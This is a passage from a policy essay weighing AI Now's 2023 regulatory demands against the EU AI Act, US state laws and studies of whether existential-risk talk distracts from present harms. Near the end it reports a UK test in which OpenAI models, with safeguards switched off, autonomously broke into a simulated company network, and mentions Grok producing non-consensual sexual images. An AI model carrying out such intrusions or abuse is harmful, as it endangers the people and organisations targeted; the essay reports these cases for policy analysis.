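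That is a fair reply to large companies that present themselves as defenders of the lone programmer. It is less convincing against Engler, who had made the open-source case separately. Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022) quotes his argument that open models challenge the dominance of the big companies and help the public understand AI. AI Now shared both aims. It answered that open projects would still depend on the big companies for computing power. That may be true, but it does not show that paperwork would leave those projects better off.

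In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) have since made a more careful case for regulating uses. Tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening raise similar worries about fairness, so one set of rules can cover them. A language model that writes children's stories, legal documents and computer code raises different worries in each use. Rules for the model have to ignore those differences, and so end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Even so, Wang and colleagues wouldn't exempt developers from responsibility, because a few companies control the models that everyone else depends on. Their position is fairly close to AI Now's on who should answer for harm, but not on what the rules should target.

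### The dispute over audits

AI Now also disagreed with some of its natural allies about audits. Deborah Raji, whose work with Joy Buolamwini suggested that public audits push companies to fix their products, wanted the law to support independent auditors. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three co-authors studied auditing in fields such as finance and environmental protection, and argued that outsiders need access to AI systems, legal protection, and an official body to oversee their work. Less than a year later, AI Now urged governments to "displace audits as the primary policy response to harmful AI".

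The AI Now Institute credited *Gender Shades* and other outside audits with galvanizing public campaigns. It was more worried about companies that audit themselves or pay a consultancy to do it. Nobody had agreed on which harms an auditor should look for, so an auditor could choose the least embarrassing ones. An auditor might show that a hiring tool treats men and women alike without considering whether employers should use such a tool. Companies had also learned to offer audits in place of stricter measures. Washington State passed a face recognition law, with Microsoft's support, that required audits, although many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. Independent researchers, meanwhile, can work only as long as companies let them. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.

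Raji could accept most of this. She and her co-authors had themselves concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable, and Meta's behavior supports their case for legal protection. Some of AI Now's own remedies also depend on testing. The ban it favored on emotion recognition at work requires no audit of accuracy, but a company that has to prove its hiring tool is fit for sale can only do so by testing it, and a regulator who doesn't take the company's word will want someone independent to check. Medicines, which AI Now itself used as a comparison, go through trials before they reach the market. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who has to pay for the evidence, and whether a product stays on sale while people gather it.

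### What the EU adopted

The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024, and it includes a chapter on the duties of GPAI model developers. The brief's five demands had the following outcomes.

| Demand | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| A wide definition of GPAI | The Act covers models with "significant generality" that can perform a wide range of tasks. This leaves out most face recognition programs and benefits formulas, though the rules for high-risk uses may cover them. |
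| Action on risks inside the model | All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document the model. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the wider dangers. |
| Duties throughout the product cycle | Developers and deployers both have duties. |
| No escape by disclaimer | A developer can't disclaim the duties on GPAI models. But a company that forbids high-risk uses of a finished AI system need not give its documentation to someone who adapts the system for one. |
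| No narrow tests | Developers of models with systemic risk must use standardized tests that reflect the state of the art. Gebru and her colleagues had said that no stable state of the art existed. |

Engler and the industry also got an exemption from the documentation duties for developers who release a model as free and open-source software, unless the model has systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can add other models, for instance because many businesses use them. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, protect them from theft and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes this duty as a defense against dangers regulators don't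 know about.

Gebru and her colleagues had not asked for a threshold of this kind, but FLI's staff had suggested one when they defended the pause. A small model can learn to mark down women's job applications as easily as a large one, so the threshold has little to do with the harms in the brief. Wang and colleagues add that a program that spreads misinformation may need little computation, while a harmless climate model may need a lot. They would use such thresholds only as a last resort, against severe risks that rules about uses can't address in time. The risk that a model might help someone build a biological weapon fits that description much better than biased hiring does.

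Myers West said in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that when OpenAI asked for regulation of models above some threshold, it was excluding everything it already sold. The EU mostly avoided this problem, because its basic duties also apply to models below its threshold and outside estimates put GPT-4 above the EU's threshold.

By late 2026 the roles in the hiring example were almost reversed. The developer of the language model had legal duties under the Act, while most of the duties of the company that turns it into a hiring tool had not yet started. The duties on GPAI developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on that second date, but in June 2026 Parliament and the Council approved the Digital Omnibus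 on AI, a law that amends the Act, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law also moved the rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for GPAI models and refers developers to a code of practice instead. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also criticized the postponement in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real".

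The Omnibus did add one simple prohibition of the kind AI Now prefers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as Grok did on X at the start of the year. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth banned practice, alongside emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. For another year, someone rejected by a biased hiring tool must rely on discrimination and data protection law, the kind of existing law that AI Now wanted regulators to enforce in 2023.

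## Does concern about advanced AI draw attention from present harms?

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Emily Bender gave one of the fullest versions of the distraction claim in an August 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The magazine's February 2024 print edition ran it under the blunter title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction".

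Hanna and Bender argued that AI companies had drawn attention away from harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They cited a Center for AI Safety statement, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cited Sam Altman's testimony to Congress that the technology could go "quite wrong". That summer, AI executives made voluntary promises to President Biden, which Hanna and Bender called toothless. In their view, the companies supported their warnings with junk science that outsiders couldn't check, and this misdirected regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

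This is a claim about motive as well as effect, and the essay offers little evidence for the effect. Its closest example is the set of promises to Biden. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a later essay by O'Sullivan in the magazine Noema, points to specific institutions. Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned discrimination and labor, but it placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. The UK set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Philanthropists from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, put a lot of money into AI safety, and O'Sullivan thinks young researchers went where the funding was.

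### The argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the claim as a formal argument to test it. Seven philosophers and social scientists, mostly at European universities, wrote the paper. One of them, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

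In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. They asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

| Alleged effect | Objections |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. More money could also pay for work on present harms. |
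| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the extinction statement too. Executives have influence because their companies are rich, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down their dangers. |
| Companies steer public discussion toward the future | There is little evidence that they do. When Google's image generator produced biased pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. |
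| Politicians write laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. |

The second premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and his co-authors replied that attention isn't a fixed quantity. They cited an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organizations had held steady or grown while worry about extinction rose. They conceded that some trade-offs could exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so someone has to decide how much effort to give it.

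Their conclusion that the argument lacks empirical support is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument. Their version also requires critics to defend all four effects, when Hanna and Bender need only one. The comparison with tobacco is weak, because a warning that your product may be powerful enough to end the world is also a kind of advertisement. The evidence about Newsom is out of date, since California now has a law on frontier models.

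*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms is also work on catastrophic risk, which gives some independent support to the objection that attention isn't fixed. But this can't be true of all work on present harms, and legislatures still have limited time.

### What headlines do to people's worries

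Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

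Hoes and Gilardi took real news headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they differed in content but not in tone. One group of participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

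The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They mostly did not lower people's ratings of present harms, contrary to what the distraction claim predicts.

| Rating of present harms | Effect in an earlier study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
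| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

These significance levels allow for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not hold up in their third study, which they ran partly to check earlier results. Participants in that study also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause present harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

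This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a committee that spends the spring on one bill can't use that time for another. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after a single reading, while Hanna and Bender were worried about years of lobbying and press coverage.

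### Two research fields that rarely meet

If talk of catastrophe had drawn attention from present harms, we would expect to see the effect in research, where the two concerns have separate fields, usually called AI safety and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, counted papers at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted 69,290 papers by title and abstract, and the researchers checked samples with a second model and by hand.

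Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, and overtook ethics in 2025. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total throughout. Silva and Oduro write that safety is "overshadowing" ethics. That may be true of prestige or influence on policy, but ethics kept its share of papers. It might have grown faster without the competition, but paper counts can't show whether it would have.

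Silva and Oduro's stronger finding is that only 11 percent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none name Black communities. Silva and Oduro warn that their definitions produce part of this result. They used a narrow definition of safety, taken from the policies of frontier developers, and classified most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so it is "partly true by construction" that research on race counts as ethics. They therefore also checked how researchers described racial harm, whatever the field. Only three of 254 papers focused on race described the harm as a matter of safety.

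The growth in safety research isn't mostly about doomsday either. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 deal with controlling untrustworthy models, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. That small number should reassure people who worry that researchers have abandoned problems like wrongful arrests to study rogue superintelligence, but it won't reassure people who fear superintelligence.

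Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how the fields of AI ethics and AI safety treat each other. (Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind.) They used a language model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and checked some of the scores themselves. About 95 percent of the papers didn't seriously engage with the other field. Only 1.5 percent of ethics papers and 0.3 percent of safety papers openly confronted it. Yet the fields share several problems, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, and secrecy about training data.

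AI safety and ethics researchers rarely work together either. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. This makes it less likely that safety grew by recruiting established ethics researchers. It could still have attracted students and grants that ethics would otherwise have received, but none of these studies tracked funding.

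### Frontier laws and the fate of Colorado's

American state law looks like better evidence for the distraction claim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws mainly address catastrophic dangers from frontier models and would do little for someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

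In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination, assess their systems' impact and manage the risks. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the state's new act, which covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Companies must tell people when they use such software and, within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, explain its role. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists what the legislature removed from the earlier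 act, including the impact assessments and risk-management programs. Companies must offer human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and only the attorney general can enforce the act.

A rejected job applicant in Colorado will be able to find out that software was involved and challenge the result. But the employer no longer has to check for bias beforehand, a step AI Now had wanted companies to take. An applicant who sees only the explanation for their own rejection will find it hard to discover that a tool marks down women in general.

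Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses while its duties on model developers stayed in force. Hanna and Bender would have predicted this pattern, but people gave other reasons for Colorado's change. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, attributes it to extensive industry pushback, complaints that the law was too complex, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, after which the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. Even the 2024 law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

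The pressure continued when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to start the narrower rules at least twelve months after publishing them, or to give businesses a grace period. The objections were about cost and feasibility, not about whether superintelligence was more urgent.

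Industry opposition therefore explains the delays better than distraction does. It may also explain why frontier laws have fared better, since they bind a handful of very large developers, whereas a law on automated decisions binds employers, banks and insurers across a whole state, and the Chamber represents more than three million businesses. Musk signed the pause letter, and his company xAI then sued to block a law against discrimination by AI. That supports Hanna and Bender's suspicion of the people who warn about catastrophe, but xAI attacked the law openly in court and had no need to distract anyone.

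Concern about advanced AI may still draw attention from present harms less visibly, if a governor who has signed a frontier law feels that AI has been dealt with. California gives some reason to doubt this. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the state's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's, so California will then have both a frontier law and rules on automated decisions.

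### How far the models have come

Hanna and Bender's claim about AI capabilities has held up less well. They wrote that large language models had no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions. They also called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that in March 2025 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, the best public models reached the same success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours, using a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.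 Task length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The UK AI Security Institute described a more alarming test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The conditions favored the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and the models did original security research to find one.

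Hanna and Bender complained that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its models solve problems absent from their training data. A network with no intended solution is a fairly good test, because the models had no answer to memorize. If the four scholars meant in March 2023 that far more powerful systems were not coming, they were wrong. FLI had asked for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 because it expected such systems, and they arrived within four years.

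Other parts of the statement still hold. The institute's test showed what a person could do with these models. It didn't show that the models have minds, or that they would attack anyone on their own or escape human control. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) still warns that human-like performance doesn't prove a human-like mind, while granting that AI systems can act with some autonomy. This position is better than the Scientific American essay's because it keeps the warning about "digital minds" without predicting what the software will be unable to do. The statement's view that builders are accountable for what they build matters more when the product can break into a company.

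The progress also shows a limit of arguing from realized harm. We can learn a lot about false arrests and botched benefits decisions from incidents recorded up to 2025, because these happen often and in similar ways, but those incidents don't show how much damage a model would do with abilities that no earlier model had. Regulators who waited for a record of that damage could act only after it had happened. The missing record doesn't show that the danger is large, so anyone who wants rules against it has to argue from tests like the institute's and from a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

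The distinction between deployed systems and feared ones has blurred. Customers can use GPT-6.2 Astra, though with its safeguards on. Grok was a leading company's chatbot when people used it to undress strangers in photos, and the US military reportedly ran Claude inside its targeting system. In 2023 someone could ask regulators to deal with systems in use and leave frontier models for later, but frontier models are now in use too.

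### Where the critics stand now

The AI Now Institute responded to these years by making its case depend less on whether AI works. In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, it argued that the industry's path would leave the public poorer and less free "whether or not the technology even works well", though it added that the technology often doesn't. The institute called it misplaced to debate hypothetical worlds or focus on whether a single application is good or bad, and asked instead whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

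Further progress in AI doesn't weaken this focus on corporate power, since a company whose models can do 27 hours of skilled work is more powerful than one whose models can't. But the argument now relies less on the kind of evidence that made the harm claim persuasive. An auditor can measure how often a program misreads darker-skinned women's faces, while there is no comparable test for whether OpenAI has too much power. Some of the report's economic claims were also rash, such as that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon.

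AI Now has also changed its strategy. In remarks the institute republished, Amba Kak said that it had concentrated on government policy but that this would not succeed without power built from below. *Artificial Power* therefore presents organized workers, who can bargain over how employers use AI, as the most promising source of that power. It still calls for bans on the most harmful uses and for regulation at every stage of a system's life. The doubts about relying on legislatures look reasonable after what happened in Colorado.

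Hanna and Bender stood by their criticism of hype in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. In 2024 Gebru and Émile Torres traced the intellectual roots of AI safety to the eugenics movement, an account that Silva and Oduro build on. That account may help explain why so few safety papers mention race, but a movement's origins have no bearing on whether a model can break into a network.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 mocked FLI's fears as science fiction, have adjusted the most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They therefore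 want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.
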